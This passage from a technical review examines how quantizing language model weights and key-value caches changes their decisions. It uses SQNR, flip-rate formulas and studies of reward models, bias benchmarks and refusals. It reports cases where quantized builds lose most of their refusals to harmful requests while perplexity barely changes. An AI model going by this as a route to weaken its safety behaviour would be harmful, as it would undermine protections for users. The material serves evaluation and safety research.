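| Llama-3-8B, round-to-nearest | 60.2% | 33.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPTQ | 84.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, AWQ | 84.9% | 71.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SpQR | 93.6% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | 91.5% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

All of these builds retain more of their commonsense performance than of their knowledge or reasoning performance, but there is little evidence that the signal-to-noise ratio explains this. The agreement rates involve no comparisons between tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured the ratio only on encyclopedia text, HellaSwag and GSM8K, none of which is a knowledge benchmark, so there is no measured ratio to compare with the loss of knowledge. Even with equal noise, GSM8K scores might fall further than HellaSwag scores, because GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, where one wrong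 step can spoil the answer, while HellaSwag only requires it to choose among four endings.

*A Layer Importance Metric for Quantization Accounting for the Speed-Quality Trade-off* reports that on Gemma 3 1B, the SQNR of feed-forward outputs, averaged over all 26 layers, was nearly the same for every test prompt. This average can hide how much the prompt affects individual layers, and the test used a few ordinary prompts rather than whole benchmarks.

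### How errors grow from layer to layer

The error that a layer adds is only part of the error in its output. Zhou and colleagues describe the accumulation with a simple recurrence:

R(next) ≈ G × R + Q

R is the noise-to-signal ratio entering a block of the model, Q is the noise that the block's rounding adds, and G is the factor by which the block amplifies or shrinks the noise it receives. Iterating this formula with measured values of G and Q closely reproduced the observed noise, explaining 98% of the variation on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K on a logarithmic scale.

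Most of the error at every depth was inherited from earlier layers. The smaller Qwen3 models amplified it through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. Small differences in G compound over many layers. With G at 1.1, noise power grows 6.7 times over 20 blocks, a loss of 8.3 dB, equivalent to losing more than one bit of precision. This helps explain why, at 3 bits with GPTQ, Qwen3-0.6B retained 30.6% of its performance and Qwen3-14B retained 87.9%. At 2 bits, all five Qwen3 models retained less than 9%, whatever their size.

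### The linearity theorem

There is also a theoretical argument for average power. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that when rounding errors are small, the perplexity of a quantized model is approximately

perplexity of the original + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_L t_L²

Here t² is the power of a layer's weight errors divided by the power of its weights, which is one over the weights' SQNR. Each layer has its own constant α, which depends on the model but not on how it is quantized.

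The proof treats perplexity as a smooth function of the weights and expands it around their trained values. The first term is the slope times the error. Malinovskii and colleagues assume that training has reached a local minimum of perplexity, where the slope is zero, so this term vanishes. The next term is the curvature times the squared error. They also assume that errors in different weights don't interact much and that the curvature is about the same throughout a layer once they adjust for the size of its weights. Each layer then contributes its squared error times a constant. They checked the second assumption on samples of weights from a small model, OPT-125M.

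Removing a bit roughly quadruples t², so it should also roughly quadruple the rise in perplexity. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B come fairly close. The original model has a perplexity of 5.61 on encyclopedia text. Their own quantizer, HIGGS, rotates the weights and rounds them to a grid suited to a bell curve. With it, perplexity was 5.91 at 4.26 bits and 7.11 at 3.25 bits, so the rise grew from 0.30 to 1.50, a factor of five. Across builds of this model, the formula predicted perplexity accurately above about 3 bits but not below.

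Malinovskii and colleagues used the constants to give more bits to the layers that affect perplexity most, while keeping the average at 3.25 bits. This lowered perplexity from 7.11 to 6.39, nearly halving the increase caused by quantization. An unweighted average over layers would not reflect how much the layers differ in their effect on perplexity.

The theorem covers the error in the weights, which corresponds to M, but does not cover N. Malinovskii and colleagues state that it has "no direct bearing" on methods such as GPTQ that minimise the error in a layer's output. According to Jokar, the two kinds of error match only when the activations vary equally in all directions. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues show that the direction of the error also matters, so the theorem supports only part of what SQNR users assume.

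### SQNR as a guide to sensitive layers

Engineers used SQNR to decide which layers need more bits before anyone had a theorem for language models. In *A Practical Mixed Precision Algorithm for Post-Training Quantization*, Pandey, Nagel and colleagues (2023) quantize one part of a network at a time and rank the parts by the SQNR of the network's final output. They then lower the precision of the least sensitive parts first until they reach a target for speed or accuracy. Using 8 bits for all weights and activations reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 81.3% to 18.8%, while mixed precision kept it at 80.6% with the same amount of computation. Most of the recovery came from giving more bits to some activations that had very low SQNR.

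The SQNR ranking is less reliable for language models, though still useful. In *A KL Lens on Quantization*, Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) rounded one layer at a time to 8 bits in six models built wholly or partly from state-space layers, an alternative to attention. They ranked the layers by SQNR and by rise in perplexity, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.71 across the models in their results table, although their text gives 0.76. At 0.71, about 86% of pairs were in the same order, close to the agreement that Zhou and colleagues found between methods.

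KL divergence did better than SQNR on average, with a correlation of 0.79, but worse on two of the six models. The result also supports their theory less than Kong and colleagues suggest. Their proof concerns the divergence from the original model to the quantized one, which had a correlation of −0.13 in their experiments. Only the divergence in the reverse direction beat SQNR.

They also give a simple proof that SQNR can fall while perplexity stays the same. Adding the same constant to the score of every possible next token leaves the probabilities, and therefore perplexity, unchanged, but it can make the SQNR of the scores as low as one likes. The opposite problem, where the response changes but SQNR hardly does, is more worrying for refusals. Rounding could move the score of "Sure" just past that of "I cannot" while leaving about 100,000 other scores alone.

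### The same inputs suffer under different methods

Quantization affects some texts more than others, and a benchmark average hides this variation. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less probability models assigned to each of 10,000 web documents after quantization. It tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and several 3-bit and 4-bit weight-only methods, including GPTQ and AWQ. Different methods tended to produce large errors on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods applied to the same model. The correlation was lower for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.66.

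The 1,000 documents with the largest errors under each method also overlapped. The average overlap between two methods' sets, as a share of all the documents in either, was 0.51, against 0.05 by chance. That is roughly 675 documents in common, where chance would give about 100.

The original model largely determines which texts will have large errors, before a quantizer is chosen. Chang and colleagues trace this to the size of the hidden states. With 3-bit methods, the correlation between a document's error and the size of its final hidden states was between −0.58 and −0.83, so documents with smaller hidden states tended to have larger errors. Their explanation is that the model rescales hidden states before each feed-forward block, and in the upper layers the small ones come out larger than the rest. These larger inputs then multiply the rounding errors in the weights. The documents with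 the largest errors had fewer outliers in their hidden states. Outliers in the weights or activations being rounded still make the rounding grid coarser, but they don't predict which texts will have large errors.

Their experiments also support the account of accumulating error. In a 3-bit version of Mistral-Nemo-12B, perplexity on the worst-affected documents was 8.67, compared with 5.60 for the original model. Restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05, whereas replacing the feed-forward outputs in the upper half of the model with those of the original lowered it to 6.05. Much of the error had therefore accumulated before the last layers.

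If refusals follow this pattern, the same borderline prompts should flip in many different builds, and developers could identify them from the original model. However, Chang and colleagues tested models on the likelihood of web text and on factual questions from a dataset called PopQA, but not on harmful requests.

The evidence conflicts on which facts are lost most often. On PopQA, Chang and colleagues found that accuracy fell least on questions about the least and most popular subjects, while questions in between lost over 10 points in a 3-bit Mistral-Nemo-12B. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits and found that rare facts were lost most often. Facts that no other model in their study answered correctly were lost six to eight times as often as facts that all of them answered correctly.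 Scoring may explain part of the conflict, because Chang and colleagues measured accuracy, which can't fall far on obscure subjects if it was low to begin with, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly.

They also test perplexity as a stand-in for ability. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity lost more accuracy on factual questions. But at the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. Errors of equal size also did not always do equal damage. On Llama-3.2-3B, they replaced the real rounding error with random noise of the same power. With the noise, perplexity was the same, but the model lost 3.1 times as much accuracy on TriviaQA. In models without rotation, however, rounding harmed the ability to retrieve information from the prompt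 far more than random noise of the same size did, because rounding sets many small activations to zero.

### From ability to refusal

SQNR predicts well how builds of one model rank in ability, especially when they differ only in the number of bits. It predicts less well how much ability they lose, and the total-energy version is useless for comparing models of different sizes. Refusals might not follow the same pattern, for several reasons.

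More noise nearly always lowers a benchmark score, because an able model starts well above chance and enough noise pushes it back towards guessing. Refusal has no equivalent reference point, and borderline prompts can flip either way. SQNR could therefore predict perfectly how many responses flip without predicting whether refusals become more or less common.

The range of damage also differs. Much of the agreement that Zhou and colleagues found comes from 3-bit and 2-bit builds, where performance falls steeply. In their comparison of methods on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the 4-bit builds retained 87% to 99% of performance. Someone choosing between two such builds may care about a change of one or two points in refusals, which is close to the size of the differences the study excluded as near ties. A median SQNR over channels may also reveal little about the refusal direction,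 whose ratio researchers have to measure separately.

The linearity theorem doesn't carry over to refusal margins either. It requires the slope of perplexity to be zero at the trained weights. There is no reason for the slope of a refusal margin to be zero there, since training doesn't maximize or minimize the gap between "I cannot" and "Sure". The first-order term in the expansion therefore remains. It grows in proportion to t rather than t², so it doubles with each bit removed instead of quadrupling, and it can matter while errors are still small, since at 30 dB t² is 0.001 but t is 0.03.

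The slope term can raise or lower the margin, depending on the direction of the errors, whereas squared errors can only increase perplexity when it is at a minimum. Malinovskii and colleagues note for perplexity that the slope term averages out if a quantizer's errors are random with a mean of zero. But a build's weight errors are fixed, so the term doesn't average out for its users. Two builds with the same SQNR in every layer could therefore move refusals in opposite directions.

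## Decisions near the boundary: reward models, bias tests and refusals

A quantized model's rounding errors combine to shift the score behind each decision slightly. The shift reverses a decision only if it favours the other option and is larger than the margin. A simple statistical model uses this to estimate how often decisions flip, and researchers have checked it closely on reward models and less closely on bias tests and refusals.

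### From noise power to flip rates

When rounding changes a model's weights slightly, the margin m of a decision changes by approximately ε, the sum over all weights of each weight's rounding error times the slope of m with respect to that weight. If the errors are uncorrelated and each has power Δ²/12, where Δ is the rounding step, the variance of ε is Δ²/12 times the sum of the squared slopes. Its standard deviation σ is therefore proportional to Δ and doubles with each bit removed.

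A build has the same weight errors on every prompt, but the slopes differ between prompts, so ε does too. The model treats these values as draws from a bell curve with mean zero, whatever the margin. After quantization the margin is m + ε. A positive margin turns negative if ε is below −m, and the probability of that is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Negative margins work the same way with the signs reversed, so

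P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

The table below illustrates how losing two bits affects two hypothetical behaviours. Every decision starts with a margin of 3σ in the first behaviour and 1σ in the second.

| Margin in the starting build | Flips in the starting build | One bit fewer | Two bits fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.13% | 6.7% | 23% |
| 1σ | 16% | 31% | 40% |

In both rows, SQNR falls by about 6 dB with each bit removed. For the behaviour that starts at 3σ, removing one bit multiplies the flips by 50, and removing the next multiplies them by only 3.4. For the behaviour that starts at 1σ, neither removal even doubles them. A behaviour that starts at 6σ would change almost not at all with the first bit removed, so it could look immune to quantization and then begin to fail a bit or two later. The last removals do more damage on real grids. Going from 4 bits to 3 on the symmetric grid multiplies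 the step size by 7/3 rather than 2, which would reduce a margin of 3σ to 1.3σ and raise the flip rate to about 10%.

The decisions that make up a behaviour have margins m of many sizes, and the behaviour's flip rate is the average of Φ(−|m|/σ) over those decisions. *QuantiBias* uses this average to explain why one quantized build can change behaviours with small margins and leave others unchanged.

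The margins also depend on the test. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small model that reads a question with several named options and gives each option a probability. Rounding its weights to 4 bits in small groups flipped 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks, where the original model did little better than guessing. Both tests used the same weights with the same rounding errors, so any SQNR computed from the weights would be identical.

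Churn and shift should grow at different rates as bits are removed. Flips in opposite directions near the boundary cancel completely if margins just above zero are as common as margins just below it. Otherwise they cancel only partly and leave a small shift, which is proportional to σ² by the derivation in *QuantiBias*. The shift therefore quadruples with each bit removed, while churn only doubles. This assumes that ε averages zero over the prompts. If a build's errors push most margins the same way, the shift contains another term, which is proportional to the average push and doubles with each bit removed.

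### Reward models and judges

A reward model scores a chat model's replies. Developers use these scores to train chat models, filter training data and pick the best of several replies. The higher-scoring of two replies counts as the preferred one, and the difference between their scores is the margin. Reward models are convenient for testing the formula because researchers can read the margin directly, without needing a judge to interpret the replies.

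*The Vulnerability Window* covers eight reward models and three chat models acting as judges. The reward models' weights were quantized to 4 bits using up to four methods: the floating-point formats NF4 and FP4, round-to-nearest, and GPTQ. On 2,985 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark, quantization flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of the reward models' decisions. In the most striking case, a 1-billion-parameter model in NF4 changed 119 decisions (4.0%), but its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became right.

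The researchers estimated σ as the standard deviation of the change in the score difference, rather than fitting it to the flips. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 89% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ, as the formula predicts. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30. For the smallest model in NF4, it predicted that 11.8% of the pairs not used to estimate σ would flip, but only 7.5% did. The researchers have no explanation for the gap.

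With chat models as judges, the formula could instead predict too few flips. These judges read both replies and answer "A" or "B", and the margin is the gap between the scores of the two letters. For Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Judges changed decisions even at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a bell curve allows almost no flips. A refusal is also a choice between next tokens, so it is more like a judge's decision than a reward model's. The formula therefore can't be relied on as an upper limit on flips in refusal decisions.

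*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a much better fit for two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Across about 100,000 token choices in each model, with weights and activations at 4 bits, the bell curve matched the observed flip rates to within 0.1 points on average in one model and 0.8 in the other. The researchers fitted σ to the flips, however, so the result is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for predicting the number of flips from the noise. Near-ties flipped 47% and 51% of the time, about as expected if the errors had no preferred direction.

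Larger reward models flipped fewer decisions, mainly because their margins were wider relative to the noise. In NF4, the noise σ was 34% of the spread of the margins in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 10% in an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. The share of decisions within 2σ of the boundary was 24.9% in the smaller model and 7.0% in the larger one. Across models, this share correlated more strongly with the flip rate (0.96) than σ did (0.78).

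On the 1-billion-parameter model, GPTQ reconstructed the original about three times as accurately as round-to-nearest but flipped more decisions (9.2% against 7.0%), which is direct evidence against ranking builds by average error. GPTQ minimizes an average error in layer outputs, and that average gives no extra weight to errors that move a margin.

The direction of the flips varied too. In a harder test, the reward models had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem over three wrong but persuasive ones. Round-to-nearest made the four smaller models of one family less accurate, with 146 choices going from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. NF4 had a similar effect on that family (73 against 35) but made two models of another family more accurate (13 against 41). Harmful flips can outnumber helpful ones just because a good model has more right decisions to lose. In the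 smallest model with round-to-nearest, 30.7% of wrong decisions near the boundary flipped, compared with 16.1% of right ones. But base rates don't easily explain why NF4 made the two models of the other family more accurate, which suggests that some builds shift margins in a particular direction.

For someone checking a build, the margin is most useful for finding the decisions at risk of flipping. When a RewardBench decision that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the flipped decision had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time, and the bell curve added nothing to this ranking. Counting flips on 200 examples from the same test gave a better estimate of how many decisions would flip than the formula did, with an average error of 1.0 points rather than 2.4. The formula was better for predicting flips on a different test, because it takes that test's margins into account, which a flip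 count can't do.

### How far the noise reaches

At 8 bits, low precision flips almost only decisions that the original model made by a thin margin. At 4 bits, it flips confident decisions more often. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models that choose among fixed options. Before quantization, the smaller model gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and most of its flips were on these questions.

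| Build | Share of its flips where the original was below 0.7 | Highest original probability that it flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit integer) | 100% | 0.663 |
| FP8 | 98% | 0.867 |
| Q4_K_M | 90% | 0.941 |
| NVFP4 | 86% | 0.969 |

The builds rank in the order that their formats' typical SQNR would suggest, including the two 8-bit builds. The last column shows an extreme value, which could depend on a single question. Confident flips were rare even at 4 bits. NVFP4 changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the smaller model had made with a probability of at least 0.9, and 28 of the 19,233 such decisions by the larger model. A developer with millions of users would see such flips every day, but a test set of 500 prompts would probably contain none.

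### Why averaging squared errors loses information

A chat model also makes a decision at every token it writes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted changes in the top-ranked next token across 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 models. The original and the copy always read the same preceding text, so one flip could not cause others later on. When the changes in the margins are small compared with their spread, the result is

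flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (average size of the change in margin) / 2

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero. If 2% of tokens have margins below 0.1, for example, the density is 0.2 per unit of margin. If compression changes margins by 0.5 on average, the flip rate is 0.2 × 0.5 / 2, or 5%. The formula divides by two because only a change towards the boundary can cause a flip. In the median copy, 50.4% of the changes at thin-margin tokens were in that direction. The Gaussian model leads to the same formula when margins are spread widely, but the formula doesn't require a bell curve. For each type of text, it came within 9% of the observed flip rate.

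The formula uses the average size of the change, whereas common measures of compression damage, such as KL divergence, average its square. For small changes, a token's KL divergence grows with the square of the change in its scores. Averaging KL over the text and taking the square root therefore recovers the average size only if all tokens change by similar amounts. Suppose each token in a 100-token text has a KL of 0.01. The square root of the average and the average of the square roots are then both 0.1. If instead one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0, the square root of the average is still 0.1, but the average of the square roots, which reflects the number of flips, is only 0.01.

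Real texts differ in how evenly the divergence is spread across tokens. On school mathematics problems, models are nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. For these problems, Felicio found that the average of the square roots of the per-token divergences was 0.38 times the square root of their average, compared with 0.75 times for encyclopedia text. As a result, the number of flips for a given KL divergence varied about fourfold across models and texts.

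Total variation avoids the problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, and it grows in proportion to the change at each token, so averaging loses nothing. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of copies between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts. KL was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of the pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one text, this happened with KL in only 0.2% of pairs.

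Felicio did not test SQNR, but SQNR also averages squared errors, so it should have the same weakness. It can rank builds of one model on one set of prompts and still be misleading when the prompts change, for example from encyclopedia text to jailbreaks. Even an exact count of flips would not show how much harm they do. When two copies of Gemma-3-4B were compressed by deleting weights, nearly the same share of tokens flipped on the mathematics problems, but one copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

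### Social bias: large churn, small averages

Developers train chat models not to rely on stereotypes and, when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it, to say that they can't tell. Tests of social bias usually report one average per dataset, where answers that flip in opposite directions can cancel out.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made five quantized builds of each of ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ran all 50 on 13 bias datasets. Even where a dataset's overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. The 21% figure comes from a dataset of conversations, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge of the replies. On two other free-text datasets, this judge's labels often showed changes in bias that were not there, so the figure may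 be too high. Two multiple-choice datasets, including BBQ, needed no judge, and 13% to 14% of their responses flipped.

Answers that the models were uncertain about flipped most often after quantization. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalized entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it divides it evenly. Between 10% and 20% of answers flipped when entropy was above 0.66, and fewer than 2% did on most datasets when it was below 0.33. On a dataset about social stigma, where the models were almost certain that they couldn't tell, under 1% flipped. To test whether uncertainty caused flips, the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it. More of its answers flipped, although the training may have changed other things too.

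More of the aggregate bias measures changed at fewer bits, as the SQNR rule predicts. About 2% changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. But the measures were as likely to improve as to get worse, so the rule predicted only the amount of change. Averages over a whole dataset also hid opposite shifts for different groups of people. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3% for questions about short people and rose by 7% for questions about men, which a single noise figure per build can't explain.

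Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones in this study, although larger reward models were. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one study counted significant changes in averages and the other counted flips. Size may also widen some margins and not others. A larger reward model is better at telling a good reply from a bad one, but a larger chat model has no better grounds for choosing between two people when the question doesn't contain the answer.

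Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found a shift in a consistent direction. They gave three chat models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They then took the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer from each lower-bit version.

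| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stereotyped answers, 8 bits | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 6 bits | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 4 bits | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 bits | 6.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 4.0% | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| Rise in perplexity, 3 bits | 27.5% | 10.2% | 83.3% |

Within each model, the share of new stereotyped answers rose or stayed level as the number of bits fell. From 4 to 3 bits it rose 2.7-fold to 6.2-fold, although the rounding step only slightly more than doubles. In the Gaussian model, flips increase by this much when margins at 4 bits are between about 1.3σ and 1.8σ. Perplexity was a poor guide to differences between models. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose much less than Qwen's, but its share of new stereotyped answers was three times as high. According to the abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in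 all three models, but in the paper's results this is true only of Mistral.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization created biased behaviour that the original models did not have. Their method can't establish that, because five attempts with little randomness show only which answer the model prefers, and the stereotyped answer could have been a close second. They also counted changes only in questions that started with no stereotyped answers, which could only gain them. Questions that had always drawn the stereotyped answer drew it only 71% of the time at 3 bits. Noise would cause both changes. Stereotyped answers still rose overall, from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, because the original models gave many more unbiased answers than stereotyped ones, so more of them could change. "Unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

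The way each study scored BBQ probably explains much of the difference between their results. Rath and Maliakkal listed the options with letters, and the models mostly chose "unknown", so many answers could move towards a stereotype. Hua and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, and their models gave "unknown" almost no probability. The models were therefore mostly choosing between two groups of people that were nearly tied, and answers flipped in both directions.

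*QuantiBias* compares several behaviours in the same builds. Qwen3.6-27B kept refusing 98% of direct harmful requests and answering about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, from a 4-bit build down to one with about 1 bit per weight. The share of open-ended replies in which an independent judge found stereotypes rose only slightly, from 23.8% at 4 bits to 26.7% and 26.6% in the two smallest builds it scored. A different benchmark of biased continuations showed a clearer rise under the same judge, from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% in a build labelled 2-bit.

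The proposed explanation is that safety training directly rewards refusing and choosing "unknown", which gives those decisions wide margins, but doesn't directly train the model to avoid volunteering stereotypes. This explanation fits the pattern, but *QuantiBias* infers the margins from the behaviour instead of measuring them, so the experiment doesn't test it independently.

### Refusals: shrinking margins and one-sided errors

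For refusals, the evidence on margins is thinner, and some of it suggests that random noise is the wrong picture. Kaya summarises *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026), a study of sixteen models, as finding that quantization shrinks decision margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. A linear formula makes it possible to compare the two ideas:

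new margin = c × old margin + b + noise

If c is between 0 and 1 and the other terms are zero, every margin shrinks but none changes sign, so no decision flips. With noise, smaller margins make flips more likely. If c = 0.6, a refusal margin of three times the noise's standard deviation shrinks to 1.8 times, and the flip rate rises from 0.13% to 3.6%. The offset b shifts every margin in the same direction, so it can raise or lower the refusal rate even without noise.

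Other studies find that margins shrink in some cases but not all. In *The Vulnerability Window*, round-to-nearest shrank the smallest reward model's margins by about 41%, with almost no offset, but adding c and b to the predictive model improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 cases. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit attention, compares the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens before and after direct quantization. The gap narrowed on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. Restricting the comparison to those questions excludes cases where the margin vanished, so the true narrowing is probably larger. An unchanged answer on a truthfulness question may therefore be closer to flipping than it was before quantization.

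Khan and Tiwari tested the linear formula on their small decision model and found an offset instead of shrinkage. Felicio found that margins fell about as often as they rose, but this is weak evidence against shrinkage because it covers only tokens that were already close to the boundary, where losing a fixed fraction of a thin margin makes hardly any difference. Wide margins could shrink considerably without affecting this result.

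*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026; also summarised by Kaya) provides the most direct comparison for refusals. It examines the margin of the reply's first token and compares real 4-bit rounding errors with isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction among the weights. The noise model predicted too few flips. The refusals that failed were those with the smallest margins in the original model. Margins therefore seem to identify the refusals at risk, as they do for reward models, but predictions based on the size of the noise underestimate how many will fail.

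By contrast, Felicio found that on ordinary text, standard compression methods moved margins by 91.5% to 100.5% as much as isotropic noise with the same KL divergence. The difference is possibly because different refusals depend on the same few directions in the model's activations. An error along one of those directions would move many refusals together, which is an offset in the linear formula. Next-token decisions on ordinary text have less in common, so their errors are more likely to average out. Neither study tested this explanation. The first token is also only part of a refusal, since a model can begin to refuse and then comply, so churn in whole replies must be measured separately.

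Comparisons with random noise need several draws to be reliable. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with random weight noise of the same power. Rounding left a 0.6-billion-parameter model 3.4 points less accurate than the noise did, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 11.9 points more accurate, so errors of equal average size had quite different effects. But a second draw of noise in the smaller model gave an accuracy 5.2 points away from the first, so the 3.4-point gap could be luck, though the 11.9-point gap is harder to dismiss.

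A developer may be able to spot thin margins without measuring them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantized AI agents, proposes using the original model's failure rate as a warning sign, on the grounds that a model that already makes some errors has more decisions near the boundary. Gemma-4, for example, tended to invent tools that did not exist, and quantization made this worse. For refusals, this suggests paying most attention to the kinds of request that the original model sometimes answers instead of refusing. The failure rate is only a rough guide, however. Of two Qwen models, the one with the lower original failure rate (0.26% versus 0.38%) deteriorated more (by 0.95 points versus 0.09).

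In the Gaussian formula, Φ(−|m|/σ) never exceeds one half, however large σ becomes, so noise with no preferred direction can turn at most about half of a model's refusals into compliance. If a build's refusal rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, its errors must be pushing the margins of most harmful prompts in the same direction.

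## Refusal under a quantized key-value cache

Qwen-2.5-7B refuses 99% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. When its key-value cache is rounded to 4 bits and its weights are unchanged, it refuses 10%. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) report this and many smaller losses in eleven chat models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They suggest that refusal depends on a few dimensions where the signal is weak, so noise that looks harmless on average can overwhelm that signal. Their data are good evidence against a single safe noise level, but weaker evidence for this explanation.

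### Rounding only the cache

For each token, every layer stores a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value holds the information it contributes to them. Storing keys and values in FP8 halves the space they take, which lets a server handle more users or longer texts. The serving program vLLM now also has 4-bit and 3-bit cache formats, which vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* compares with FP8.

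Xu and colleagues tested nine models with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters, plus Yi-1.5-34B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The weights stayed at 16 bits. Their code rounded the keys and values, then converted them back to 16 bits before attention used them, which reproduces the rounding error without saving memory. In most tests, each token had its own scale and offset at each layer, so all the channels of its key shared one step size.

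The study used 1,894 prompts: 520 from AdvBench, 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, 450 from XSTest (250 harmless and 200 harmful), 541 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 63 of its own. WildGuard classified each reply as a refusal or not. The main result is the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance, called "lost refusals" below. The study also measured perplexity and the mean squared error of the cached numbers. It did not compute SQNR from this error, but two caches of the same model have the same signal power, so the ratio of their errors gives the difference in SQNR.

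### Lost refusals and perplexity

With the cache at 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity is only 1.03 times the original, but the model loses 15.2% of its refusals. This is the paper's main example of a failure that doesn't show up in perplexity. However, the 15.2% counts only refusals that became answers. Mistral lost 50 of its 328 refusals on AdvBench, but its refusal rate fell only 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 44 requests that it used to answer must have become refusals. In total, the outcome changed for about 18% of prompts. Mistral did give 50 new harmful answers, but it looks like a model with many borderline decisions rather than one whose safety training has collapsed.

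Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, loses only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rises from 6.4 to 31.0. Some of this robustness is also misleading, because the share of harmless XSTest requests that it refuses rises from 7.6% to 30.4%, and WildGuard counts some garbled replies as refusals. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys, Llama lost 18 refusals, but when they rounded the values as well, it lost only 8. For 16 prompts, the model stopped refusing when only the keys were rounded but not when both were. Its replies to these prompts averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded and 76 with both rounded, and the short replies were much less coherent. The extra noise had improved the score by turning harmful answers into broken text.

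The table shows some cleaner comparisons.

| Model and cache | Perplexity, relative to original | AdvBench refusal rate | Lost refusals | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 1.52 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% | 16.4% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
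| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 4.9 | 96.9% → 55.8% | 43.7% | 7.2% → 52.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 335 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% | 16.4% → 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 4.8% → 97.2% |

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a hidden failure than Mistral. At 3 bits its refusal rate falls by 17 points, while its perplexity rises by only 26% and its over-refusal doesn't change. Gemma's perplexity rises twice as much, but its refusal rate hardly changes. Phi and Llama have almost the same relative rise in perplexity, but one model's refusal rate falls by 41 points while the other's rises by three. No perplexity limit could separate the safe caches from the unsafe ones in this group.

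### No common threshold, and sudden failures

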